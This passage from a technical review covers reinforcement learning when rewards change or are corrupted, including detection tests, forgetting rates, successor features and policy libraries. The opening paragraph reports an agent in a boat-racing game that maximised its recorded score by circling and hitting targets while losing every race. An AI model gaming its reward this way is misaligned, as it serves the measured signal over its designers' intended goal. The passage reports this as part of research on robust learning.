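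Software and badly chosen measures can also corrupt a reward. Everitt and colleagues cite a boat-racing game whose designers wanted the agent to win races. The agent instead earned a high recorded reward by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, and it lost every race.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that without any assumption about the corruption, no agent can reliably learn the true reward. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every possible environment has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function compensates, so the observed rewards are the same. An agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and if it earns a true reward of 0.9 a step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. It follows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret any agent could have.

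Allowing for corruption may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues also considered an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one and knows that just a few states are corrupt. They constructed problems in which its regret can still be close to the maximum, reaching 0.9 per step out of a possible 1 when 10 states might be corrupt. The agent eventually settles on the state that seems best given its observations, but that state has the lowest true reward in another environment with the same observations.

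The difficulty arises because an ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has nothing to check a wrong reading against. To address this, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another. For example, people can evaluate selected situations carefully, or the agent can learn from an expert's choices.

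If at most q states give corrupt reports, the agent can recover a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or by taking a majority vote among reports from more than 2q states. For example, suppose X's reward was 10 and at most one of three new reports about it is wrong. Readings of 5, 10 and 10 mean that the reward is still 10, while three readings of 5 mean that it has fallen to 5.

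Under these conditions, an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite time, and its average regret per step then tends to zero. The proof uses random exploration and gives a very loose upper bound on that time. With 10 states, 4 actions and an average of at most 5 steps between any two states, the bound is about 21 billion steps. The majority vote fails if more reports are wrong than the designer assumed. Three copies of one faulty program would give the same wrong answer, and people who evaluate the agent may share a bias.

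### Changes that ordinary behaviour can't reveal

An agent can't detect some changes, such as the rise in B's reward in the two-option example, until it does something new. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study a similar problem in dynamics, such as a weakened robot joint that the current task doesn't use. If a healthy and a faulty robot behave identically under the current policy, passive monitoring can't distinguish them, however long it lasts. The fault matters only when a later task needs that joint.

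Their method tests individual parts of the robot before it learns its next task. Suppose a test command should move a healthy joint by 10 cm and a half-strength joint by 5 cm. The method predicts both responses, then compares the actual response with them. If the joint moves 7 cm, it falls 3 cm short, which is 60% of the 5 cm shortfall expected at half strength. This suggests that the joint has about 70% of its normal strength.

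The method uses these comparisons in three stages:

1. **Locate the fault.** It sorts each test result into one of a few categories and updates the probability that each part is faulty. The next test is the one that should most reduce the expected loss for its cost.
2. **Estimate the damage.** It updates the estimate of a part's strength only when the result is more likely with a fault in that part than with no fault. Errors in this estimate never affect the search for the fault's location.
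3. **Decide whether to use the robot.** It corrects the commands to the weakened part and computes a cautious estimate of performance on each possible task. If that estimate is too low, a safe fallback policy takes over.

The correction multiplies each command by E[g]/E[g²], where g is the joint's remaining strength. If g is known to be 0.7, the factor is 1.43. If g is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, the factor is 1.4, because overcorrecting a stronger joint would also cause errors. For a 90% guarantee, the cautious estimate is the predicted return minus three standard deviations. If the predicted return is 100 and the standard deviation is 5, the estimate is 85, and the robot attempts the task only if the minimum acceptable return is 85 or lower.

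The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robot and its possible faults. The method also assumes that at most one part has changed, and it doesn't consider changes in the reward function. But the same principle applies to the corridor, where the robot should choose tests whose results differ between the possible causes.

| Test | X pays 5 | Obstacle | Unobserved condition | Faulty sensor at X |
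|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to Y several times | Average 6 | Average 3 | Average 6 | Average 6 |
| Measure X's reward with a second instrument | 5 | 10 on arrival | 10 or 0 | 10 |
| Check X's sensor with a known reward of 10 | Reads 10 | Reads 10 | Reads 10 | Reads 5 |

Trips to Y would reveal an obstacle, but they wouldn't show whether the reward at X really fell or the sensor is faulty. If those are the two main possibilities, checking the sensor is more useful, and the robot doesn't have to give up trips to X to do it.

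### Telling the agent

Operators who change the reward function themselves already know why rewards have changed. If they decide that X is now worth 5 and tell the robot, it can go to Y on the next trip without first ruling out a faulty sensor, as long as it is more than 80% confident that the notice is correct.

In the two-option example, the agent lost a total of 129 in reward over 10,000 steps by probing B every 20 steps and reacting late to its rise. An agent correctly told of the rise when it happened would avoid the whole loss. Information about the source of variation can help people too. Pulcu and Browning report that in earlier studies, people adjusted correctly to noise when the task explicitly signalled its level or made it obvious.

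Notifying an agent of a change is less valuable when ordinary experience quickly reveals it. Zhang and colleagues compared COREP, which had to infer how the dynamics were changing, with an agent that had full information about the changes. COREP performed almost as well. In those tasks, each movement gave some evidence about the dynamics.

Operators can't tell the agent what has changed if they don't know themselves, for example when users' tastes have drifted. The agent must also be able to use the information. A fixed policy that doesn't take the objective as an input can't respond when told of a change, and a language model may have older, conflicting instructions in its context (covered in a later section).

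The notice may also be wrong, but the agent can often check it without losing much reward. Suppose the operators report that B's reward probability has risen to 0.95, and the agent tries B 10 times, returning to A if it gets fewer than eight rewards. If the notice is correct, the agent wrongly returns to A about 1% of the time. If B's probability is still 0.4, the agent wrongly stays with B about 1% of the time, and it earns 4 less reward on average over the 10 trials than it would have from A. This check works only if the reward signal is reliable. If the sensor at X always reads 5, a reading of 5 can't confirm a notice that X's reward has fallen to 5.

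## Updating behaviour once a change is known

Detecting a change doesn't correct the agent's reward estimates. Suppose the agent has chosen A 1,000 times when A's reward probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and its estimate of 0.4 for B is accurate. It keeps choosing A until its estimate for A drops below 0.4. If that estimate is the plain average of all A's rewards, after n more choices it will be about (800 + 0.2n)/(1,000 + n), which stays above 0.4 until n passes 2,000. By then the agent has earned about 400 less in expected reward than it would have by switching to B immediately.

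### How fast to forget

A constant learning rate gives recent rewards more weight. The agent updates its estimate as the Kalman filter does, but keeps α fixed. If the estimate starts at 0.8 and the action's mean reward is now 0.2, the estimate averages 0.2 + 0.6 × (1 − α)ⁿ after the agent chooses that action n times. A sliding window averages only the latest rewards.

| Estimate of A | Choices until it falls below 0.4 | Reward lost | Standard deviation while A pays 0.8 |
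|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2,000 | 400 | 0.013 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 110 | 22 | 0.028 |
| Window of 200 choices | 134 | 27 | 0.028 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 11 | 2 | 0.092 |

The last column shows that fast forgetting makes the agent's estimates noisier. A standard deviation of 0.092 does little harm when B yields 0.4. If B yielded 0.7, however, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 would estimate A's value at below 0.7 about 14% of the time, even though A is better. With a rate of 0.01, this would happen well under 0.1% of the time. The mistake can also last, because an agent that switches to B stops collecting the rewards that would correct its estimate of A.

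The window and the learning rate of 0.01 give equally noisy estimates but discount old rewards differently. The learning rate responds sooner to the large fall in A. After 200 choices, though, it still gives rewards from before the fall 13% of the weight, while the window has dropped them all. If A fell only to 0.35, just below B, its estimate would drop below B's after 178 choices with the window and 219 with the learning rate.

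An agent that knows when the change happened can do better than either. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive the best weight to put on the average of the old data when estimating a quantity that has shifted by M:

weight on old data = (σ²/n_new) / (M² + σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new)

Here σ² is the variance of a single reward, and n_old and n_new are the numbers of rewards observed before and after the change. With 1,000 old rewards, 20 new ones and σ² = 0.16, the old average should get 2% of the weight if A has fallen to 0.2, but 44% if A has fallen only to 0.7. The agent therefore shouldn't discard its old data after a small change. It can't apply the formula exactly, because it has to estimate M from the same few new rewards.

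### Discounting, windows and restarts

Faster forgetting helps in case one, where the agent keeps choosing A. In case two, B improves, and the agent also needs a reason to try B again. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses two versions of UCB that give it that reason. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past reward by a factor γ at each step, and sliding-window UCB keeps only the last τ steps. Both forget at every step, whichever option the agent chooses, so B's record shrinks while the agent chooses A. The optimistic margin for B then widens until the agent tries it again.

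For rewards between 0 and 1, sliding-window UCB gives each option a score of

average reward in the window + √(ξ × log τ / N)

where N is the number of times the agent tried the option within the window and ξ is a constant. With τ = 400 and ξ = 0.5, the agent would try B about 13 times in every 400 steps if the observed averages matched the true ones. Over 10,000 steps with no change, those tries lose about 126 in reward. That is similar to the cost of probing B once every 32 steps, but the agent needs no separate detector. When B's reward probability rises to 0.95, a run of rewards keeps its score above A's and the agent moves over.

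Garivier and Moulines also prove that an agent can't adapt without incurring this loss. A learner whose regret grows only logarithmically when nothing changes must have regret of at least order T/log T in some problems where rewards change. Such a learner tries B only about log T times in T steps, so B can improve unnoticed during gaps of roughly T/log T steps. With well-chosen settings, the two forgetting methods have regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can guarantee a better order.

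The right discount factor γ for past rewards depends on how much the rewards change. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) uses γ = 1 − ¼√(S/T) for S abrupt changes in T steps, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 steps, one change gives a memory, 1/(1 − γ), of about 400 steps, and 25 changes give 80. For gradual drift, *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) uses γ = 1 − K^(−1/3) × (V/T)^(2/3), where K is the number of options and V is the total amount of change. With two options and V = 0.6 over 10,000 steps, the memory is about 820 steps. In deployment, S and V are seldom known in advance.

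The two methods perform similarly in practice. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports that the window did slightly better in experiments and that both had much lower regret than unmodified UCB1. Discounting needs only two running totals per option, whereas a window must store the last τ rewards. *Agent57* (2020), a deep agent for Atari games, uses a simplified sliding-window UCB to choose among its exploration settings, because their usefulness changes as the agent learns.

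A restart, as in DARLING, discards all earlier data at once. Restarts suit large, rare changes that a detector can find reliably, because between changes the agent can use all the data collected since the last restart. Discounting and sliding windows suit frequent changes or fast drift, which a detector would flag too late, but they make estimates noisier even when nothing is changing.

### MORPHIN: raising exploration and learning rates

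MORPHIN, the Q-learning method that de la Rosa and colleagues tested on the moving goal and the road junction, is a compromise between constant forgetting and a restart. After an alarm, it keeps its whole table of action values but changes how it explores and learns.

MORPHIN detects changes with a Page–Hinkley test, which adds up how far each episode's reward lies from the running average and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold H. In the experiments, H was 300 and the reward for reaching the goal was 100, so an agent that had been reaching the goal every time would trigger an alarm after missing it in about four episodes. After an alarm, MORPHIN resets the probability of a random action to 1 and lets it decay again.

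The learning rate doesn't wait for the alarm. At every step MORPHIN computes the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value it had predicted. It then sets

α = α_base + (α_max − α_base) / (1 + e^(−(|error| − k)))

Suppose α_base is 0.1, α_max is 0.5 and k is 5, as in the experiments. An error of 1 gives a learning rate of 0.107, an error of 5 gives 0.3, and finding nothing where a reward of 100 used to be gives almost exactly 0.5. The setting k has to match the scale of the rewards. In the two-option example no error exceeds 1, so with k = 5 the learning rate would hardly change. Large random rewards would also raise the learning rate when nothing had changed.

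In the grid with the moving goal, MORPHIN took an average of 136, 175 and 168 episodes to converge after the first three changes. Ordinary Q-learning took 256 episodes after the first change and failed to converge within the 300 available after the others. MORPHIN needed about 23,300 steps in total, compared with 40,700 for Q-learning.

However, the ordinary learner was a weak competitor because it reduced its exploration once and never raised it again. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of exploring more from that of learning faster. Keeping the old table helped less than one might expect, since MORPHIN adapted no faster to the later changes than to the first, even though they returned the goal to earlier corners.

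### Why a local change can require new behaviour everywhere

A single reward can determine the best action in states far from it. Suppose a corridor has an exit at each end, T1 and T2, 24 steps apart. Reaching T1 gives a reward of 4, reaching T2 gives a reward of 2, and the discount factor is 0.97. Even one step from T2, going to T2 is worth 2, while walking 23 steps to T1 is worth 4 × 0.97²² ≈ 2.05. T1 is therefore the better goal from all 23 states between the exits.

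If T1's reward falls to 1, the best direction reverses in all 23 states. Even one step from T1, moving into T1 is worth 1, while walking to T2 is worth 2 × 0.97²² = 1.02. An agent that stores a value for each action would have to correct its values along the whole corridor. An agent with a model of the corridor could change only T1's reward and work out the new values by planning.

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this into a test called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA:

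1. The agent trains everywhere, with 4 at T1 and 2 at T2.
2. T1's reward falls to 1. The agent now starts every episode close to T1, behind a one-way passage, so it sees only the area around T1.
3. The agent trains everywhere again, and the researchers measure how much training it needs before it goes to T2 from the middle.

An agent that replans properly during the second phase goes to T2 from the start of the third phase, so its LoCA regret is zero. In a small grid, a learner that built a model and replanned for every state had zero regret. Its regret was still zero when it learned its model ten times more slowly, because each phase runs long enough for learning to finish. Sarsa(λ), which learns action values without a model, had a regret of about 14,900 training steps, and Q-learning had 39,500.

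Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They call an agent adaptive if it reaches nearly the best possible return from all starting points during the second phase, while still training only near T1.

| Agent | Study | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model, updates the values of random states | Wan and colleagues | Adapted | The new reward spreads to every state |
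| One-step model, updates only the current state's value | Both | Failed, or adapted late | Distant values stay as they were |
| Two-step model | Both | Failed, or adapted late | Predictions assume the old policy |
| MuZero | van Seijen and colleagues | Adapted late | Probably updates values only for visited states |
| PlaNet and DreamerV2 | Wan and colleagues | Failed | Old data or forgetting |
| Linear Dyna | Wan and colleagues | Failed | Plans from inputs that match no real state |
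| Adaptive linear Dyna | Wan and colleagues | Adapted | Plans from states it has visited |
| Dyna with neural networks | Wan and colleagues | Failed | Old data or forgetting |

The two-step model performs badly because it predicts where the agent will be two steps later from only the current state and the first action. During training, the old policy chose the second action and headed for T1, so in distant states the model never represents taking two steps towards T2. In the 2020 study, models that predicted more steps ahead learned a single task faster but adapted more slowly to the change.

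MuZero, a deep agent known for strong play in Atari games, had a lowest regret of about 2,200 steps on a version of Mountain Car, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). PlaNet, which learns a model from images, couldn't solve that version, so the 2020 study drew no conclusion about that agent.

Partial adaptation can be worse than none. In the 2022 study's grid, Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and received a reward of 1. Two of the model-based learners had lowered their estimates of T1's value in nearby states but had not learned to head for T2, so they moved back and forth and mostly received no reward.

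### Old data in the replay buffer

PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn their models by sampling from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. After T1's reward falls from 4 to 1, a large buffer still contains many records of the old reward. In a later experiment with such a buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1 at the end of the second phase, the average of an equal number of 4s and 1s.

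Clearing the buffer creates the opposite problem. Wan and colleagues cleared it when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 random episodes from the area around T1. DreamerV2 then learned the new reward correctly but lost its predictions for everywhere else. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where training a neural network on some inputs can worsen its predictions for others. Adaptive linear Dyna avoided it because, in its simpler model, each input affects the predictions for only a few others.

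An ordinary replay buffer deletes its oldest record when it is full. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proposes a buffer that deletes the oldest record in the neighbourhood of the new one, once that neighbourhood holds a set number of records. After a local reward change, each visit to the affected area therefore replaces an old record from that area and keeps the records from elsewhere, without the agent having to detect the change.

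At the start of training, a separate network uses random movement to learn which states are neighbours. It places states that are one action apart close together and pushes other pairs apart. With this buffer, the neural-network version of Dyna adapted on Mountain Car and a small grid, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted on a task with a simulated robot arm. On Mountain Car the buffer held about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary one. An ordinary buffer of the same small size failed in the grid, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

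DreamerV2 learns from sequences of steps, so deleting individual records would leave gaps in them. The researchers instead blanked out only the old rewards and kept the movements, which were still correct.

The method has practical limits. The agent compares each new record with every stored one. The network that defines neighbours stays fixed, so it would go out of date if the dynamics changed. The test tasks were also simple enough to explore with random movement, and reaching a goal with the robot arm took only about 25 actions.

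Dividing the model can make adaptation faster. In Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the agent groups states by their rewards and keeps a separate model and buffer for each group. In these tests it consistently formed three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. When a classifier detects a reward at T1 that doesn't fit the earlier pattern, the agent clears T1's buffer and retrains only T1's model.

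Three complete models took three times the memory and computing time of one. A lighter version shares one network but gives each group its own final layer for predicting rewards, and it used about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. Both versions adapted much faster than local forgetting. The advantage remained when Alver and colleagues added random noise to the rewards and made the ground around T1 slippery after the change. However, LoCA suits this method well because its rewards divide the states into a few clear groups.

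### How far the results extend

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as an analytical tool rather than a benchmark. It tests whether new information in one place changes an agent's behaviour elsewhere. It leaves out exploration by placing the agent next to the change, whereas a deployed agent would first have to find the change. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten desirable properties for agents that never stop learning, including the ability to learn without resets. They know of no published evaluation that shows all ten in one agent.

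Yang and colleagues tested two newer agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, but changed a simulated robot's dynamics rather than its rewards. They compared training on the full history with training on only the latest 10,000 records. The table shows DreamerV3's average return on a walking task after the change.

| Change | Full history | Latest 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently lose half their strength | 177 | 323 |
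| One motor permanently fails | 232 | 404 |
| Motor strength alternates between full and half | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

Using recent data alone helped only after large, permanent changes. When the motors lost 40% of their strength instead of half, it reduced the return by 154. In a separate set of runs, clearing the buffer once, when the motors permanently lost half their strength, gave the highest return, 425. When the strength alternated, clearing the buffer once gave 312, compared with 487 for keeping the full history. Using recent data alone barely improved TD-MPC2's return after a motor failed, and reduced it by 123 when the dynamics alternated.

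Detecting the change was easier than choosing how to respond. In all five runs, an estimator that measured how the joints responded to commands detected the permanent halving of strength one episode after it happened, but it chose the better buffer in only three. It also needed the completed record of each run, so it can't yet be used on a working robot.

These results don't carry over directly to reward changes. If only the rewards change, old records still describe movement between states correctly, so clearing the whole buffer wastes them.

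### Successor features: new weights for a new reward

Successor features keep predictions about movement separate from rewards. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for a step as a weighted sum of features φ, which describe what happened in that step:

reward = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … = φ · w

The weights w say how much each feature is worth. For a policy π, the successor features ψ are the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The value of the action is then

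Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

If the reward function changes but the dynamics don't, the successor features ψ stay valid and the agent has to learn only the new reward weights w. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a factory whose production line is stable while the prices of its products vary. The features are the quantities of each product, and the weights are the prices.

In the corridor, let φ₁ be 1 when the agent reaches T1 and φ₂ be 1 when it reaches T2. Suppose the agent is 12 steps from each exit and has learned a separate policy for reaching each one.

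| Policy | ψ | Value when w = (4, 2) | Value when w = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to T1 | (0.72, 0) | 2.86 | 0.72 |
| Go to T2 | (0, 0.72) | 1.43 | 1.43 |

After one visit to T1, the agent learns that its weight is now 1 and can immediately turn towards T2 from anywhere in the corridor. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of its policies. Barreto and colleagues prove that this performs at least as well as the best of those policies, within a margin that allows for errors in the estimated values.

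However, the agent needs a policy that reaches T2. If it learned only to go to T1, its successor features contain almost no information about reaching T2, and changing the weights can't add it. The two-step model has the same weakness. *Visual Semantic Planning using Deep Successor Representations* (2017) bounds the loss in proportion to the distance between the new weights and the nearest old ones, but this bound can be too loose to be useful. For a change from (4, 2) to (1, 2) with a discount factor of 0.97, it allows a loss of 200, although no policy can earn more than 2.

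*Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) avoids learning a policy for every goal by computing successor features for an agent that moves at random. The features are chosen so that each successor feature ψᵢ equals the feature φᵢ multiplied by a constant, 1/(1 − γλᵢ), where γ is the discount factor and λᵢ measures how much of the feature remains, on average, after one random step. The agent then learns only the reward weights w and moves towards the states with the highest values.

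Côté-Gauthier and colleagues tested their method in a grid of 84 cells where the goal alternated between two places every 250,000 steps. Its return stayed close to the maximum, dropping briefly at each change. DQN and SimpleSF, which learns successor features, lost most of their return each time. The comparison favours the new method, as the researchers point out. One version received a complete map of the possible movements before training, and the other observed its exact cell, while DQN and SimpleSF had to learn from images.

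Values based on random movement can also mislead the agent. They are enough to reach a single goal, but with two goals the agent may choose the wrong one. After T1's reward falls to 1, T2 is the better exit from all 23 states in the corridor. An agent using random-walk values still goes to T1 from the 10 states nearest it, because a random walker there tends to reach T1 much sooner than T2. Penalties can cause a worse failure. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues describe a mouse that must pass between walls of lava to reach cheese. A random walker would probably touch the lava, so the gap between the walls gets a negative value and the mouse never enters, although it could walk straight through.

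All these methods need features that can express the new reward. If a third place in the corridor started giving reward, neither φ₁ nor φ₂ would represent it. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives the example of a reward that is highest when a feature is near some preferred value. If the only feature is temperature, a weighted sum can favour hotter or colder but not 20 degrees. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) proves some guarantees for rewards that the features can't express exactly, and uses the rewards from earlier tasks as features.

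Successor features lose their main advantage when the dynamics change. If an obstacle blocks the way to T2, ψ is wrong even if the weights are accurate. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) notes that the features and the predictions built on them must then both adapt, which can make learning unstable. An agent that mistakes an obstacle for a lower reward would change w instead and undervalue T2 even from states beyond the obstacle.

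## Storing and reusing policies for rewards that return

A restart discards everything the agent learned before the alarm, including policies it may need again. A single table of action values also loses old policies, because learning a new reward mode overwrites the values for the old one. A policy library stores a separate policy for each mode, often with a model of that mode's rewards and dynamics. After a change, the agent checks whether a stored mode fits the new data and, if one does, reuses its policy.

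### When a library is worth keeping

Suppose an agent takes 300 steps to learn a policy from scratch and 20 to recognise a stored mode. If the reward switches 20 times among four modes, an agent that always restarts spends 21 × 300 = 6,300 steps learning. An agent that stores its policies learns each mode once and spends 20 steps on recognition after each change, for a total of 4 × 300 + 20 × 20 = 1,600 steps.

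If modes seldom return, the library wastes time, because the agent checks its stored modes before it starts to learn a new one. Let L be the relearning time, R the recognition time and q the fraction of changes that bring back a stored mode. With probability p the agent matches a returning mode to the wrong policy, takes W steps to discover the mistake and then relearns from scratch. The library saves time if

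q > R / (L − p × (W + L))

With L = 300, R = 20 and no mistakes, the library saves steps if more than 6.7% of changes are returns. If 10% of matches are wrong and each mistake lasts 100 steps, this threshold rises only to 7.7%. But if the modes are so similar that recognition takes 150 steps, 30% of matches are wrong and each mistake lasts 200 steps, the library breaks even only if every change is a return.

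Recognition is usually quicker than relearning because the agent already has an estimate of the new rewards, so it can use CUSUM instead of GLR. For example, after moving to B, the agent would need only about 8 probes of A to recognise that A's reward had gone back to 0.8.

Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, calculated how much a learner that tracks a changing average can gain from reusing data when earlier values return. If the average changes S times among M values over T steps, a learner that starts afresh at each change has a total error of order √(S × T), even if it knows when the changes happen. A learner that also knows which value has returned can pool all the earlier data for that value, which reduces the error to order √(M × T). With 100 changes among four values, that is a fifth as large.

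Their algorithm, which knows neither the change points nor the values, matches this better rate up to logarithmic factors as long as S is at most about √T. Over 10,000 steps, that is about 100 changes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The limit is unavoidable because the learner loses some accuracy before it detects each change, and stored data can't remove that loss. As in their earlier work on missed changes, the learner observes the tracked quantity at every step and doesn't choose actions.

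### Hidden modes

Choi, Yeung and Zhang, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, formalised recurring changes as a hidden-mode Markov decision process. It consists of several Markov decision processes, called modes, which share the same states and actions but may differ in their rewards and dynamics. One mode is active at a time, and the agent observes the state but not the mode. The next mode depends only on the current one, not on the agent's actions. Their example is a lift, which might have morning-rush, evening-rush and quiet modes.

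A more general method, which treats every pair of mode and state as a separate hidden state, would also work but needs many more parameters. With M modes, N states and K actions, the hidden-mode model has N²MK + M² parameters, while the general method has M²N²K. Choi and colleagues tested the hidden-mode model on a traffic problem with 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions, where it has 393 parameters instead of 1,152. Their learning algorithm estimates how likely each mode was at each step, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the model, and repeats until the estimates settle. This algorithm was faster and needed less data than the general method, which didn't finish in a reasonable time on problems with several hundred states.

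The definition allows each mode to have its own reward function, but the algorithm infers modes only from state transitions, so it cannot distinguish modes that differ only in their rewards. Inferring modes from rewards as well would fix this. Suppose A is rewarded with probability 0.8 in one mode and 0.2 in the other, and the mode switches with probability 0.01 at each step. If the agent starts certain that it is in the first mode, four unrewarded tries of A in a row raise the probability of the second mode to 77%.

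The designer must also specify the number of modes. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) introduced RL-CD, which removes that requirement. RL-CD keeps one model of the rewards and dynamics per mode and scores each model by its recent prediction errors. The model with the smallest error determines which policy the agent uses. If every model predicts badly, RL-CD creates a new one.

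These models take a lot of memory. With 100 states and 4 actions, each mode needs 40,000 transition probabilities and 400 reward estimates, whereas a table of action values has only 400 entries. The threshold for "badly" also matters a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019) ran RL-CD on a problem with one change, and it created more than four models.

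### MBCD

RL-CD works only with a finite list of states. MBCD, short for model-based RL context detection, extends the idea to continuous states and replaces the error score with a form of CUSUM. Alegre and colleagues introduced it in the same paper that applies CUSUM's delay formula to reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. **Predict.** Each mode has five neural networks. Given the current state and action, each network predicts the mean and variance of the next state and the reward. MBCD combines the five into one normal distribution, which is wider where the networks disagree.
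2. **Compare the stored modes.** For every stored mode k, MBCD keeps a CUSUM total W_k, which measures how much better mode k predicts recent observations than the current mode does.
3. **Consider a new mode.** Another total, W_new, compares the current mode with an imaginary model whose prediction misses the observation by δ standard deviations. It grows when the current model misses by more than that.
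4. **Choose.** If any total exceeds a threshold h, MBCD switches to the mode with the largest total and resets them all. If W_new is the largest, MBCD creates a new model and starts its policy as a copy of the current one.
5. **Learn.** MBCD stores each experience under the current mode. Every 250 steps it retrains that mode's model, and it trains the mode's policy on both real experience and the model's simulated steps.

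MBCD starts testing for changes in each new mode only after a warm-up period, once the five networks' predictions agree, because an untrained model predicts everything badly. It would miss a change that happened during the warm-up.

Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on HalfCheetah and on a maze where a particle moves towards a hidden goal. In HalfCheetah they damaged joints, added wind or changed the target speed, and in the maze they moved the walls or the goal. Changing the target speed or the goal changes only the reward function. They compared MBCD with SAC, which learns without a model; MBPO, which uses one model and one policy for all modes; and GrBAL and ReBAL, which train in advance to adapt their models quickly.

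| Test | Rivals | Result for MBCD |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, modes return during learning | MBPO, SAC | Near-optimal reward when modes returned, while the rivals did not reuse what they had learned |
| HalfCheetah, a change every 25 steps after training | MBPO, SAC, an oracle with no delay | Total reward close to the oracle's |
| HalfCheetah, random joints disabled every 100 steps | GrBAL, ReBAL | Higher reward, but more variable |
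| Maze, no advance training | MBPO, SAC | Reward stayed high through the changes |
| Maze, modes unlike those in training | GrBAL, ReBAL | A brief drop, while the rivals did badly |

The paper plots the returns but says only that detection took a few steps. It was this fast in HalfCheetah even with h = 100, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³. Simulated robots move predictably, so a wrong model can produce a very large score in a single step. Rewards of 0 or 1 provide much less evidence per step, so detecting A's fall from 0.8 to 0.2 with h = 100 would take about 120 steps.

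MBCD also has more difficulty detecting a new reward function than the return of an old one. For each predicted quantity, the new-mode score is (z² − δ²)/2, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the current model missed. In HalfCheetah, the predicted quantities are 17 state variables and the reward, and δ was 2. If only the reward changes, the state variables still lower the total score. By this formula, the reward prediction has to be wrong by about 7.3 standard deviations before W_new rises on average, compared with 1.7 if the reward were the only quantity. This penalty doesn't apply to stored modes, because MBCD compares their predictions directly with the current mode's.

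### Context Q-learning and behaviour-aware detection

Context Q-learning, by Padakandla and colleagues, saves memory by storing a table of action values for each mode instead of a model. To detect changes, it records the state, reward and next state at every step and tests whether the distribution of these records has shifted. The test therefore uses rewards, although other researchers have described it as detecting changes from states. Because the records leave out the action, the test can miss a change in rewards. For example, if the agent chose actions A and B equally often and their reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 swapped, 60% of the records would contain a reward both before and after, so the test would miss the change.

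In Context Q-learning, the designer specifies the order of the modes in advance, and the agent moves to the next table at each alarm. The agent doesn't recognise which mode it is in, so if two modes alternate and the detector misses one change, it uses and updates the wrong table until a second error returns it to the right one.

Padakandla and colleagues tested change detection over 2,000 steps, with the change at step 1,000. The estimated change point averaged step 1,001 with one exploration rule and step 987 with another. Since a real alarm can't come before the change, these averages measure how accurately the test locates a change, not how long the agent waits for an alarm.

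In a test with one change and no returning mode, Context Q-learning earned 27% more reward than ordinary Q-learning. When two modes alternated, where memory should help most, it earned only 9% more (946 against 867, with standard deviations of 147 and 89). The advantage in the one-change test came from learning the new mode in a fresh table, so these results are weak evidence that storing old policies helps.

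*A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, introduces BADA, a method that compares whole stretches of behaviour instead of single steps. A neural network turns each sequence of states, actions and rewards into a point in an abstract space. After each policy update, BADA measures the Wasserstein distance between the latest points and the previous ones, which is the least total movement that would turn one set into the other. It then randomly shuffles the points between the two sets many times, and signals a change if the shuffled sets are rarely as far apart as the original ones.

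Liu and colleagues tested BADA in four scenarios of a first-person shooting game, changing the lighting, textures, number of enemies or map. They measured detection by the F1 score, which is 1 when a detector finds every change and raises no false alarms. BADA scored between 0.78 and 0.95, while the detector from Context Q-learning scored between 0.37 and 0.55. With nine changes in one run, BADA's score fell to 0.56, probably because the policy had no time to settle between changes.

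None of these tests changed only the reward function. After such a change, the agent would at first visit the same states and take the same actions, so only the rewards in each sequence would differ, and BADA could detect the change only if its network preserved that difference. The shuffling test can also react to the agent's own learning, since each policy update changes its behaviour.

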